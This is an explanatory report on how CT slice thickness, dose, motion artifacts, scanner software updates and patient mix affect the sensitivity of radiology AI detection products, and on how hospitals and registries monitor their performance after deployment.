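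This is good evidence about radiologists, but it does not show how a detection algorithm would perform on the same images, because a network may respond to an unfamiliar texture that a radiologist can ignore. Jo and colleagues changed the dose and the reconstruction method together, so the result doesn't show that a quarter of the dose is harmless with the old method. The sample contained only 48 such nodules, 44 of them solid, and the investigators excluded patients with acute lung disease or more than five nodules. One of the study's listed affiliations is ClariPi, which makes the reconstruction software.

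The image measurements give a reason for caution with AI. The quarter-dose images had less noise than the usual ones in most parts of the body. They were also sharper with 3 mm slices and a standard kernel, but with 1 mm slices and a sharp kernel they were less sharp, and the radiologists rated their quality lower. The radiologists worked mainly from the 3 mm images. An algorithm that analyzes only images with thin slices and a sharp kernel would be using the version on which the new method did worst.

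The same design could be used to test detection software. Investigators could run the algorithm on both images of each patient and count the nodules it finds in only one of them. Adding a third image, at a quarter of the dose but with the old reconstruction method, would separate the effect of the dose from that of the new method. Photon-counting scanners need a comparable test. Their very thin slices should make the smallest lesions easier to find, but a network trained on conventional images may do worse on images with an unfamiliar texture.

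### What phantoms can and cannot test

The Swiss phantom data described earlier cover more combinations of settings than any patient could undergo. Amirian and colleagues first surveyed the protocols of 21 scanners to find typical settings. They then scanned the phantom ten times at each of five doses, from 1 to 14 milligray, on all 13 scanners. One scan is missing, which leaves 649. They reconstructed every scan with both filtered back-projection and the manufacturer's iterative method. Deep-learning reconstruction was available on two of the scanners. The full set contains 1,378 series of images.

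The ten repetitions show how much an algorithm's score varies from random noise alone. If a lesion's score ranges from 0.6 to 0.7 across ten identical scans and falls to between 0.3 and 0.4 at a lower dose, the dose is clearly responsible. Soliman's experiments had no such repeats to compare with the simulated conditions. Developers could also use the phantom data to check whether scores drop gradually or at a particular dose, and whether they start to drop at a higher dose on some scanners than on others.

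The phantom cannot measure sensitivity, which is the share of diseased patients an algorithm detects, because it represents only one body. Its liver contains two cysts, a metastasis and a benign growth of blood vessels. An algorithm that detects the metastasis in all 1,378 series has found the same lesion each time, and it might still miss smaller or fainter metastases in real patients on half of those scanners. The phantom also never moves, and its size is fixed, whereas a large patient absorbs more X-rays and has a noisier image at the same scanner output.

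Paper is much denser than air, so a paper phantom cannot imitate the lung, and testing algorithms for lung nodules requires a different phantom. A network trained on patient scans may also produce unusual results on a paper phantom for reasons unrelated to the scanner.

### Which settings have the best-supported effect

Of the three, slice thickness has the strongest evidence of an effect on sensitivity. A commercial product was less sensitive on real thick slices, most of them from patients who also had thin ones, and its sensitivity fell most for the types of bleed that the partial volume effect should hide. The size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain and will depend on the shape of the lesion, the slices in the development data and whether the manufacturer sets a separate threshold for thick slices.

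The noise from a lower dose probably reduces sensitivity for small or faint lesions, on physical grounds. Soliman's simulations are consistent with this, but they show lower confidence rather than missed disease. The evidence that the kernel affects measured nodule size is stronger, because it comes from real pairs of images. Whether the kernel affects sensitivity is still unknown, because that experiment excluded the nodules needed to measure it. The Seoul results on deep-learning reconstruction apply to radiologists, so a hospital should not assume that its software will do equally well.

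A hospital that stores both thin and thick series can act on the first of these findings immediately. If the software accepts thin slices, the hospital should check that its system sends them, because an automatic rule that forwards the wrong series could reduce sensitivity more than a change of scanner would.

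## Motion, poor images and the scans that studies leave out

Two versions of the same scan contain the same patient movement, so paired experiments of this kind can't measure how movement affects an algorithm. Reconstruction treats the body as still while the X-ray tube turns around it. If the patient moves, readings taken from different angles become inconsistent, which causes errors in the image called motion artifacts. Slow movement blurs the image, while a sudden jerk can leave two faint copies of every edge. Dense structures such as the skull also produce streaks, because errors in the readings taken through them no longer cancel out.

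Blur hides small lesions much as thick slices do. Suppose a bleed is 3 mm wide and 30 HU brighter than the brain, and the head slides steadily by 6 mm during the scan. If the image were a simple average over that movement, the bleed's contrast would fall to 30 × 3/6 = 15 HU. A bleed 12 mm wide would keep its full 30 HU in the middle.

Motion can also imitate disease. A streak or a second edge beside the skull may look like a thin layer of blood. To look for clots in the lungs, doctors use a CT pulmonary angiogram, in which an injected dye makes the lung arteries bright and a clot appears as a dark gap. Dasegowda, Bizzo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Auto-Detection of Motion Artifacts on CT Pulmonary Angiograms* that motion can mimic such a gap or make an artery seem to end abruptly, and that it makes lung nodules harder to detect. The beating heart also moves the aorta, so its wall can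 appear doubled and resemble the flap of a torn aorta, according to *Reducing motion artifacts in the aorta*.

Motion degrades images more on slower scanners. Something moving at 20 mm per second travels 20 mm during a one-second rotation and 5.6 mm during a 0.28-second one. Scanners can build an image from little more than half a rotation, which shortens both distances. The aorta paper cites a comparison in which a scanner with a 0.28-second rotation and an 80 mm beam produced significantly fewer artifacts than one with a 0.4-second rotation and a 40 mm beam. At the published settings, the faster scanner would cover 30 cm of chest in about 0.7 seconds and the slower one in 2.2 seconds. But Dasegowda and colleagues note that the fastest modes do not suit very large patients, and that scanners with these modes are still a minority even in the United States.

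### How common motion is

Dasegowda and colleagues cite a rate of 35% for chest CT from their own earlier work. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (2024) reports, citing the same group, that artifacts were severe enough to affect diagnosis in 30% of outpatients' scans. This may not be a true rate, because it may come from the angiogram study, where 33 of 111 outpatients (30%) had substantial motion. The investigators built that sample by searching radiology reports for phrases such as "motion artifacts," so its percentage reflects how they chose the scans.

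Rates for head CT are probably lower, though the evidence is indirect. In the Danish study of RAPID ICH, Antulov and colleagues excluded 4.1% of consecutive emergency scans because of severe motion, metal artifacts or missing slices. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* (Kiefer, Kopp and colleagues, 2023) tested hemorrhage software that runs on a Siemens scanner in Erlangen, Germany. The paper's percentages imply that 15 of the 90 flagged scans (17%) had pronounced motion artifacts. Flagged scans are not a fair sample of all scans, because motion can itself cause a flag.

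### Evidence that motion causes errors

In several error analyses, researchers attributed false alarms to motion. In the British audit of qER, Pettet and colleagues attributed 21 of 69 false alarms to it, more than to any other cause. Motion and streaks contributed to nearly half of the false alarms in the Boston test on consecutive emergency scans. In *A retrospective analysis of the diagnostic performance of an FDA approved software*, a 2023 preprint, Pourmussa and Gorovoy blamed motion for 4 of the 25 false alarms that Rapid ICH raised at one regional medical center. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence for pulmonary embolism detection on CTPA*, which tested software that detects clots in the lungs, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) attributed 3 of 16 false alarms to breathing or to uneven flow of the dye.

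None of the last three audits reported a miss caused by motion, but they were poorly suited to finding such misses. Pettet and colleagues sorted the missed bleeds by type, not by image quality, as did Pourmussa and Gorovoy. Zhang and colleagues excluded scans with severe motion. If blur hid a lesion from both the radiologists and the software, none of the audits would have counted it as a miss.

In the Erlangen study, the software found 51 of 52 bleeds, including eight on scans with motion artifacts. The bleed it missed measured only 4 by 2 mm. If that scan also had motion artifacts, the software found eight of nine bleeds on such scans; otherwise, it found all eight. This is some direct evidence against a collapse in sensitivity, but it doesn't rule out a substantial loss, since the 95% confidence interval even for eight out of eight starts at 63%. Siemens makes the software, and one of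 the investigators is affiliated with Siemens.

Kiefer and colleagues also conclude that motion doesn't explain the false alarms, because it was about as common among false alarms (18%) as among correct alarms (16%). To test this, they needed to compare the false alarms instead with the 341 scans that the software correctly left unflagged, but they don't report how many of those had motion. If 5% did, the software would have raised a false alarm on 29% of the bleed-free scans with motion and on 9% of those without.

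The clearest comparison between scans with and without motion comes from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). In *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI* (2025), Krag, Müller and colleagues ran Cerebriu's Apollo software on scans from 775 patients with suspected stroke at a Danish hospital. Two readers agreed that 57 of the scans (7.4%) had motion artifacts.

| Result for the software | No motion | Motion |
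|---|---|---|
| Specificity for hemorrhage | 88.0% (624 of 709) | 66.7% (36 of 54) |
| Sensitivity for hemorrhage | 100% (9 of 9) | 66.7% (2 of 3) |
| Sensitivity for blocked-artery strokes | 88.6% (171 of 193) | 91.3% (21 of 23) |

Radiologists' accuracy for hemorrhage fell from 99.7% to 93.0%, while the software's fell from 88.2% to 66.7%, almost entirely because of false alarms. There were only three bleeds, too few to show a loss of sensitivity. The software's sensitivity for blocked-artery strokes did not fall.

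The patients' ages may explain part of the loss of specificity. Those with motion artifacts were 78 years old on average, compared with 67 for the others, and the software's intended age range ends at 75. The result also may not apply to CT, because the MRI sequences took about three minutes each on average and a CT scan takes seconds, so the movements and artifacts differ. The reported rate of motion also varied among the five readers, from 11% to 25% of the scans each one read.

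Simulated motion could provide cleaner evidence, but it is harder to produce than noise or thick slices because the movement has to occur partway through the scanner's readings, before reconstruction. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models* describes a method for testing algorithms on artificially degraded CT scans, but omits fast motion. The paper suggests deforming the image before simulating some of the scan angles, but notes that this would also move the lesion, so its marked position would be wrong.

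There is therefore fairly good evidence that motion causes false alarms. Little research has directly measured whether it lowers sensitivity on CT, so that claim rests mainly on how the artifacts form. Lower sensitivity is plausible for small, faint lesions. *AI-Based Pulmonary Embolism Detection* likewise lists motion and the partial volume effect as problems that mainly affect small arteries.

### Validation studies that remove these scans

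Evidence is lacking partly because investigators often exclude the scans that could supply it. Three studies of head hemorrhage did this. Pourmussa and Gorovoy's preprint and the Danish study tested Rapid ICH. *Deep Learning System Boosts Radiologist Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Warman, Warman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether Caire ICH helps radiologists.

| Study | Grounds for exclusion | Scans left out | Sensitivity |
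|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid ICH, one US center (2023) | Significant motion; unclear diagnosis | 6 of 412, four of them for motion | 71.3% (software alone) |
| Caire ICH, 600 scans (2022) | Any motion artifact; slices of 1.5 mm or less; non-standard kernel; other criteria | 74 of 600 in total | 94.5% (radiologists using the software) |
| RAPID ICH, Denmark (2026) | Severe motion or metal artifacts; incomplete scan | 36 of 880 | 87.3% (software alone) |

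In the American preprint, Pourmussa and Gorovoy describe their rule for scans with motion in two ways. According to the abstract, they excluded scans significantly affected by motion. According to the methods section, they kept such scans unless the hospital had repeated the scan without motion, in which case they used the repeat. Either way, the exclusions had little effect on the software's sensitivity, so its low value must have other causes. If all four scans removed for motion had contained bleeds that the software missed, its sensitivity would have been 67.9% instead of 71.3%.

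Warman and colleagues obtained 600 scans and analyzed 526 (532 according to their abstract). They excluded scans with motion but do not say in the text how many. The three radiologists' average sensitivity rose from 89.9% without the software to 94.5% with it, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The study also can't show whether the software helps on scans with motion, where radiologists may need help most.

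In the Danish study, a second-year radiology resident checked the scans against the exclusion criteria. Antulov and colleagues don't report how many of the 36 excluded scans had motion or how many had bleeds. If bleeds were as common in the excluded scans as in the others, about three of the 36 would have had one. Sensitivity across all 880 scans would then have been between 83% and 88%, depending on how many of the three the software found. It could have been lower if bleeds were more common among patients who moved, which is possible because a head injury can make people restless. The investigators acknowledge that excluding these scans may have biased their results.

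A reasonable argument for excluding unreadable scans is that experts can't say reliably whether these scans show a bleed, and a wrong label would distort the results too. But a repeat scan, a later CT or an MRI can often settle the diagnosis, so investigators can keep the poor scan and label it from the better one.

Studies of clot detection have similar rules. Zhang and colleagues excluded scans with severe motion and scans that the software could not analyze. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (Tudi, Abudoubari and colleagues, 2026) excluded scans that the software could not process, scans with severe artifacts and cases without a clear diagnosis. The paper lists 630 patients at three Chinese hospitals but reports results for 600, so the study may have excluded about 30. Even on the remaining scans, the software's sensitivity was only about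 81%, which implies about 52 missed cases, although the paper's error count lists seven.

The effect of exclusions on sensitivity is easy to calculate. Suppose that a hospital has 100 scans with bleeds, of which 10 are degraded by motion or other artifacts. The software finds 86 of the 90 bleeds on clear scans and 5 of the 10 on degraded ones. A study that excludes the degraded scans reports

86 / 90 = 95.6%,

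but the hospital experiences

(86 + 5) / 100 = 91%.

The difference of 4.6 percentage points means that the software misses nine bleeds in every 100, instead of the four or five that the study would suggest.

The loss grows with the share of degraded scans. At a hospital where 20% of bleeds are on such scans, perhaps because its scanner is slow, the same software would have a sensitivity of

0.80 × 95.6% + 0.20 × 50% = 86.4%.

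Two hospitals could get identical results in studies that exclude poor scans and quite different results in practice. Reporting sensitivity separately for clear and degraded scans would show the difference.

### Scans the software rejects

Some software rejects scans that are incomplete or too poor in quality to analyze. Because a rejected scan is neither a correct result nor an ordinary miss, investigators testing accuracy should report how many scans the software flagged, left unflagged and rejected, separately for patients with and without the disease. The main sensitivity figure should include rejected scans from patients with the disease in its denominator.

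Suppose the software in the example rejects four of the ten degraded scans with bleeds and finds five of the other six. Its sensitivity is 91 / 96 = 94.8% on the scans it analyzed and 91% on all scans with bleeds. The first figure alone can be misleading, because a developer could raise it by making the software reject more of the difficult scans. If it rejected all ten, sensitivity on the analyzed scans would rise to 95.6%, but the software would find only 86 of the 100 bleeds.

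Rejecting a scan with a visible warning is still safer than missing a bleed without one. In the example, the software without a rejection function leaves nine bleeds unflagged, and its output does not distinguish those scans from healthy ones. With the function, the software leaves five bleeds unflagged and marks the scans of the other four as unchecked. The hospital can repeat those four scans or move them up the reading list, but only if staff see the warning and act on it.

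Some systems do not show when an analysis has failed. In the Danish study, RAPID ICH sent marked images to the hospital's archive when it suspected a bleed. The investigators counted a scan as negative if they found no such images, so they would also have counted a failed analysis as negative. In Erlangen, by contrast, the Siemens software stored a result for every scan it analyzed, so Kiefer and colleagues could see that results were missing for three of the 435 scans.

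They excluded those three from their calculations, and other studies leave out rejected scans too. Pettet and colleagues, for instance, drew their teleradiology sample only from scans that the software had analyzed successfully, so their sensitivity figure leaves out any bleeds on scans that it failed to process.

### Detecting and correcting motion

Technologists can best deal with motion while the patient is still on the table, when they can repeat the scan with better breathing instructions or a faster setting. Dasegowda and colleagues report that most technologists at their hospital can't or don't check every scan for motion, despite instructions to do so. The researchers trained a network to detect motion on CT pulmonary angiograms, using one front-view image from each of 793 scans at three hospitals. They defined substantial motion as artifacts that affected at least half of each lung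 and limited the diagnosis.

On held-out scans from the same hospitals, the network detected motion with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 91%. When the investigators trained it at two hospitals and tested it at the third, sensitivity fell to 85% (147 of 173 scans) and specificity was 90%. Software that checks image quality can therefore perform worse at a new hospital, just as software that detects disease can. False alerts may also lead to repeat scans that expose patients to unnecessary radiation. If 10% of a hospital's angiograms had substantial motion, and the network performed as it did at the third hospital, just under half of its alerts would be correct, so the technologist should look at the images before repeating a scan.

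If the scan can't be repeated, software can try to correct the motion. *Deep learning-based motion correction* (Ozawa, Takenaka and colleagues, 2026) tested Canon's CLEAR Motion, which is designed for the lungs. The software first builds rough images from small portions of the scanner's rotation, which take less time to record and so contain less blur. Two such images from opposite directions should match if nothing has moved. A neural network estimates the movement from the differences between them, and the scanner then shifts the paths along which it spreads the readings back into the final image.

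In 56 patients, the corrected images had sharper borders between heart and lung, and two radiologists rated them better. The corrected images also had significantly more noise, which could make faint lesions harder to detect. The investigators excluded eight patients with severe breathing artifacts, so the study provides evidence about motion from the heartbeat but not about patients who cough or can't hold their breath. Canon helped fund the study and employs four of its authors. *Reducing motion artifacts in the aorta* also reports that a deep-learning method improved images, in this case those used to diagnose aortic tears.

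Neither the motion-detection study nor the CLEAR Motion study measured whether detection software found more disease afterward. The closest evidence comes from *Improving Automated Hemorrhage Detection in Sparse-view Computed Tomography* (2023), which covers a different artifact. Taking head scans from too few angles reduces radiation but produces streaks, and removing them with a neural network significantly improved automated detection of bleeds. The investigators still called for tests on scans that a real scanner had recorded from few angles. Streaks from missing angles are also more predictable than those from a moving head.

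Hospitals already have images that could directly test how motion affects a detection algorithm. Scanners with motion correction can produce corrected and uncorrected images from the same scan data, and investigators could run the algorithm on both. They could also use repeat scans, since a patient who moved and was scanned again minutes later has both a degraded and a clear image of the same lesion. Pourmussa and Gorovoy report keeping only the clear scan from each such pair.

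## Changes over time and how they are detected

An algorithm that passes a hospital's tests can miss more disease a year later, because the hospital's scanners, protocols and patients keep changing. *RAISE* (2023), a guide to the safe use of radiology AI, distinguishes changes in the images, such as those caused by a new scanner or protocol, from changes in how a disease presents. The algorithm also changes when a hospital installs a new version.

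A CT scanner can change several times between purchase and replacement. In *Assessing the stability of photon-counting CT*, investigators scanned a phantom on a Siemens scanner about once a week for two years. The scanner had notable software updates in weeks 8, 35 and 69 and notable hardware changes in weeks 8, 19 and 80. The software update notes listed better correction for scattered X-rays in the first two updates, but otherwise only general improvements in image quality. A hospital could not have told from these notes whether an update would affect its detection software.

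An edited protocol can stop software from analyzing a scan at all. The vendor Aidoc warns that after a change in protocols or metadata, users may see a bleed on a scan that the AI never analyzed. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* reports that at one large hospital in late 2023, software for detecting unexpected clots in the lungs left 21.3% of eligible scans unanalyzed. The software found 65.6% of the clots on the scans it analyzed and 60.0% of those on all eligible scans. Protocol changes may not be why those scans went unanalyzed, but a hospital that counts only alarms would overlook them either way.

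A new version of the algorithm is the easiest change to test, because the hospital can run both versions on the same past scans. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* compares two prototypes of hemorrhage software this way on 996 head scans. The newer prototype found 91 of the 103 bleeds, up from 80, but false alarms doubled from 22 to 44. A hospital can't test a new scanner this way, since it would have to scan its past patients again.

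### A software update in breast screening

The best-documented case of an update that disrupted an algorithm comes from mammography rather than CT. Researchers in Aberdeen ran Mia, a commercial algorithm from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 breast screening examinations from the Grampian region of Scotland. The examinations were done between April 2016 and March 2019 on five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines. Mia scores each examination from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score is at or above the company's preset threshold of 0.1117.

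With that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service recalled 5.0%. The problem did not show in Mia's AUC, which was 0.95. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on an older Hologic machine but had never evaluated it on this one.

The researchers gave the company a local dataset of 16,204 examinations, which it used to calculate a site-specific threshold of 0.2938. A second problem then appeared in the monthly recall rates, which jumped on four of the machines, at a different time on each. Mia had not changed, but the image headers showed that the jumps coincided with an update of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

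| | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate at 0.2938 | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First human reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| Threshold the company then set | 0.2712 | 0.4319 |

Because the machines were updated on different dates, the jumps are strong evidence that the update was responsible. If a change in the patients had caused them, it would have had to occur at each machine just as the new software was installed, without affecting the human readers' recall rate.

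With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0% on 45,444 examinations not used to set the thresholds. Mia detected 277 of the 303 cancers (91.4%), compared with 298 (98.3%) at the preset threshold and 261 (86.1%) for the first human reader. The correction therefore caused Mia to miss 21 more cancers but avoided about 16,000 false recalls. Two of the investigators worked for Kheiron, but the academic researchers evaluated the results in a secure system that the company could not access.

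The update raised Mia's scores and so caused false alarms. An update that lowered them would cause missed cancers instead, and staff might welcome the drop in recalls. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, did not receive the update during the study, so the service would have needed the old threshold for that unit and the new, higher one for the others. If it had used the higher threshold on the mobile unit, Mia would probably have missed more cancers there.

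### The closest evidence from CT

There seems to be no equally complete account of a CT scanner update. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* comes closest, but it compares different scanners instead of tracking one before and after a change. The investigators used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compared these with the output of Aidoc's hemorrhage software. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a false positive were about seven times as high on Philips scanners and almost four times as high when images contained artifacts.

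The sevenfold figure may partly reflect differences between the patients scanned on each type of scanner. Midline shift and mass effect, both signs of pressure on the brain, were associated with fewer false positives. This suggests the investigators compared false positives with correct alerts, not with healthy scans that the software did not flag. If so, a lower share of patients with bleeds on the Philips scanners would also have raised the odds. The result concerns false positives and gives no direct information about missed bleeds.

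Roschewitz and colleagues simulated an update that made images sharper and found a sudden, substantial change in the balance between sensitivity and specificity. They corrected it by matching the distribution of the AI's new scores to the distribution from before the update, which requires no diagnoses. But this correction would be wrong if the share of ill patients also changed, because the scores should then be distributed differently. It also requires access to the scores, and many commercial products give hospitals only a yes or no.

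### Comparing the software with radiologists' reports

The most direct way to monitor an algorithm is to compare its output with radiologists' reports. In November 2024 the American College of Radiology (ACR) launched Assess-AI, a national registry for this purpose (*American College of Radiology Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Quality Registry*, 2024). *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026), which has two ACR staff members among its three authors, explains how the registry works.

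A participating hospital sends the registry the algorithm's results, the radiologists' reports with identifying details removed, and data about each scan. A language model classifies each report by whether the radiologist found the disease. The registry then calculates concordance, the share of scans on which the report and the algorithm agree, and displays the hospital's figure over time beside those of other sites. The hospital's dashboard receives new figures monthly, according to the *Assess AI Report User Guide*. When a report and the algorithm disagree, a reviewer at the hospital can open the images, the report and the algorithm's output together to find out why.

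This method catches disease that the AI missed but a radiologist recorded, and the hospital can filter the results by scanner and software version. Coombs and colleagues describe how staff could trace a drop in concordance to a scanner upgrade, but their example is hypothetical. Few hospitals had much experience with the registry when Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live.

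Overall agreement between AI and radiologists can stay high despite a serious loss of sensitivity, because most scans are negative. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that Aidoc's software and the radiologists at Northwell Health, a New York health system, agreed on 97.8% of 32,501 scans for clots in the lungs. They agreed on 98.18% of negative scans and 93.75% of positive ones, which implies that about 9% of the scans were positive. If agreement on positive scans fell by ten percentage points, overall agreement would still be about 96.9%. Hospitals should therefore track agreement separately for scans that radiologists report as positive.

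### Counting how often the software raises a flag

Hospitals don't need any reports to track the share of scans that the software flags. The Scottish researchers noticed the Mia problem this way, but a threefold increase is unusually easy to see. The table shows smaller changes at an imaginary hospital with 1,000 head scans a month.

| Situation | Bleeds | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False alarms | All flags |
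|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 90% | 95% | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| All scans score lower | 100 | 80% | 97% | 80 | 27 | 107 |
| Only scans with bleeds score lower | 100 | 80% | 95% | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Bleeds harder to see, more artifacts | 100 | 80% | 94% | 80 | 54 | 134 |
| Fewer patients with bleeds | 88 | 90% | 95% | 79 | 46 | 125 |

The monthly count would usually vary between about 114 and 156 by chance. Only the drop to 107 falls outside this range, even though the software misses twice as many bleeds as before in three of the situations. In one of those three, extra false alarms almost exactly offset the lost detections. A count of 125 could result either from the software becoming worse or from the hospital having fewer patients with bleeds.

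The share of ill patients can vary widely within one hospital. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* that at their institution, Stanford, 34.8% of inpatients' head scans showed a bleed, compared with 9.1% of outpatients' and 6.5% of emergency patients'. If a hospital moves its inpatients to a new scanner, the AI will flag more of that scanner's images even if their quality is no different. Counting flags separately for each department and scanner avoids part of this problem but makes the counts smaller and noisier.

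### Watching the metadata and the pixels

A hospital can also monitor the images themselves, most simply through their DICOM metadata. A program records fields such as the software version and kernel name for every scan, and alerts staff when a new value appears or a common one disappears. It can detect a replaced scanner or an edited protocol from the first few scans, long before the hospital has seen enough patients with disease to measure sensitivity. However, it can't determine whether the change affects the algorithm's performance.

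It also fails when the image changes but the recorded fields do not. In Soliman's June preprint on acquisition settings and lung nodules, phantom images reconstructed with filtered back-projection and with GE's iterative method, ASIR, all carried the kernel name "STANDARD." He therefore measured noise, edge sharpness, the balance of fine and coarse detail, and the similarity of neighboring pixels in small patches of each image.

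A classifier using these features could distinguish phantom reconstructions that the kernel name could not, with an AUC of 0.91 when ASIR was at 30% strength, 0.98 at 50% and 0.99 at 70%. On patient scans the AUC was about 0.95. The preprint's abstract presents this, too, as a case where the kernel name did not help, but the patient scans came from two Siemens kernels with different names, B30f and B80f, so a correctly filled-in kernel field would have distinguished them. Only the phantom results therefore show that pixel measurements can succeed where the kernel name fails.

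Images made with such different kernels are also easier to tell apart than images from before and after a modest update. Soliman compared his measurements with only one metadata field, and others might have revealed the iterative method. He tested one nodule detector and did not follow any hospital over time. He acknowledges that he has not yet confirmed that the pixel measurements work across manufacturers.

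Soliman argues that registries such as Assess-AI can show that performance has changed but not whether the images or the patients changed. Assess-AI records equipment, protocols and software versions, so his objection holds only for changes that don't appear in this metadata. Pixel measurements have a similar weakness, because larger patients produce noisier images even when the scanner hasn't changed. Regular phantom scans, like those on the photon-counting scanner, would help to determine whether the imaging or the patients had changed.

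Other systems replace hand-picked features with a neural network that condenses each image into a short list of numbers, and look for a shift in those numbers. *CheXstray* (2022) reports that measures of this shift tracked performance on chest X-rays without needing diagnoses. According to *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024), an earlier version of its monitoring system also tracked performance closely when the investigators introduced artificial drift. Artificial drift may be larger or more uniform than the drift a scanner update causes, so hospitals can't assume the system will track performance as well after a real update.

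### Comparing the product with other models

The ensembled monitoring model, which Fang and colleagues published in October 2025, checks a commercial product case by case. They trained five neural networks on public head scans to detect bleeding, as the product does. Each network analyzes every new scan independently, and the system counts how many agree with the product. If disagreement is strong, the system warns the radiologist not to rely on the result. The method needs no diagnosis for the new scan and no access to the product's inner workings.

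The investigators tested it with an FDA-cleared hemorrhage product on 2,919 scans from Stanford, of which 1,315 showed a bleed.

| Product's result | Correct, all five agree | Correct, at least one disagrees | Wrong, at least one disagrees | Wrong, all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 632 | 151 | 39 | 21 |
| No bleed | 847 | 697 | 415 | 117 |

The paper labels these rows as positive and negative for hemorrhage, but the counts match its totals only if the labels refer to the product's output. The product therefore missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, a sensitivity of 59.5%. Its sensitivity may differ in daily use, because the share of scans with bleeds was far higher in the sample than the hospital's usual 16.7%.

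At least one network detected a bleed in 415 of the 532 cases that the product missed (78%). But at least one also detected a bleed in 697 of the 1,544 scans that the product correctly left unflagged, so reviewing every disagreement would take a lot of time. The investigators chose a stricter rule, under which a negative result counts as doubtful only if all five networks detect a bleed.

That rule catches only about one in five missed bleeds, whether 5% or 30% of scans show a bleed. At 5%, about 2.2% of the product's negative results are wrong. Reviewing the doubtful ones improved the accuracy of negative results by 0.41%, but about 1.4% of cases would need an unnecessary review. The trade-off was better at 30%, with a 3.4% gain in accuracy for 1.1% unnecessary reviews. These gains assume that the reviewing radiologist is always right.

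The method was more useful for catching false alarms. Reviewing the cases where the product flagged a bleed but at least three of the five networks disagreed raised the accuracy of positive results by 38% at a prevalence of 5%. Only 0.14% of cases were reviewed unnecessarily.

Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement among the six algorithms over weeks or months to detect drift, but they did not test this. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* also describes detecting drift from new scanners as a possible future use. A new scanner could impair all six algorithms in the same way, and they would then continue to agree while missing more bleeds. Agreement can also fall when only the patients change. In a subset of 281 scans, bleed size influenced agreement on positive scans more than any other feature, including scanner manufacturer, kernel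 and slice thickness.

### Why missed disease is slow to show

Radiologists notice a false alarm when they open the flagged scan and find nothing, but they learn of a missed lesion only if someone else finds it and checks that finding against the AI's output. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that reliable diagnoses are often late, costly or unavailable once an algorithm is in use, and recommends separate statistical tests for changes in the data and changes in performance.

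Even if every diagnosis is correct, measuring sensitivity takes time because few patients have the disease. Detecting a fall from 95% to 88% requires about 245 scans of patients with the disease before the change and another 245 after it, by the same calculation as for two manufacturers. A hospital with 100 bleeds a month would need about two and a half months of scans after an update, and one with 20 a month would need a year. For unexpected clots in the lungs, the published sensitivities imply about 35 cases in four months at the large hospital described earlier. That hospital would need more than two years of scans after an update, and the scanner might change again in that time.

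Small samples can also suggest trends that are not there. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports that the sensitivity of clot-detection software rose from 84.6% in one period of use to 90.9% in the next, and suggests that the software may have adapted to feedback. Those percentages fit 11 of 13 clots in the first period and 10 of 11 in the second. If these were the counts, sensitivity would have fallen instead of risen with one more miss in the second period. Frequent testing adds to the problem, because a hospital that tests every month at the usual 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alert in a year, even if nothing changes.

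Radiologists' reports are also not an independent reference when the radiologists have seen the software's output. In the University of Alabama study of hemorrhage software, radiologists' specificity was 99.8% without the software and 99.3% with it, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. They therefore reported more bleeds that were not there when they used it. If some of them were following the software's false alarms, comparing the software with their reports would count those errors as agreement.

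The same influence can hide missed disease. Suppose that radiologists find 99% of the subtle lesions that the software flags but only 70% of those it does not. If the software finds 85 of 100 lesions, the reports will contain about 84 of those and 10.5 of the other 15, so the software's sensitivity measured against the reports will be 89%. If a scanner update reduces its true sensitivity to 75%, the measured figure will be 81%. Both measured figures are too high, and the hospital sees a fall of eight percentage points instead of ten. Lesions missed by both the radiologist and the software rise from about five to eight, and the comparison includes none of them.

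*RAISE* recommends that, when a hospital suspects drift, experts review recent scans without seeing the earlier results. This keeps the software from influencing their readings, but it takes a lot of work. At the imaginary hospital with 1,000 head scans a month, 500 unflagged scans would contain about six missed bleeds if sensitivity were 90% and about eleven if it were 80%. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so even after 500 extra readings the hospital might not know whether sensitivity is 90% or 80%.

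## What regulators and professional bodies ask for

A hospital may need a year or more to detect a loss of sensitivity in its own data, so patients depend on the manufacturer's testing before sale and on continued checks afterward. In the United States and Europe, manufacturers have most of the legal duties, while professional bodies ask hospitals to run their own tests.

### How detection software reaches US hospitals

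Most radiology AI enters the US market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make the new device less safe or effective. Clearance based on this comparison does not guarantee a particular sensitivity on every hospital's scanners.

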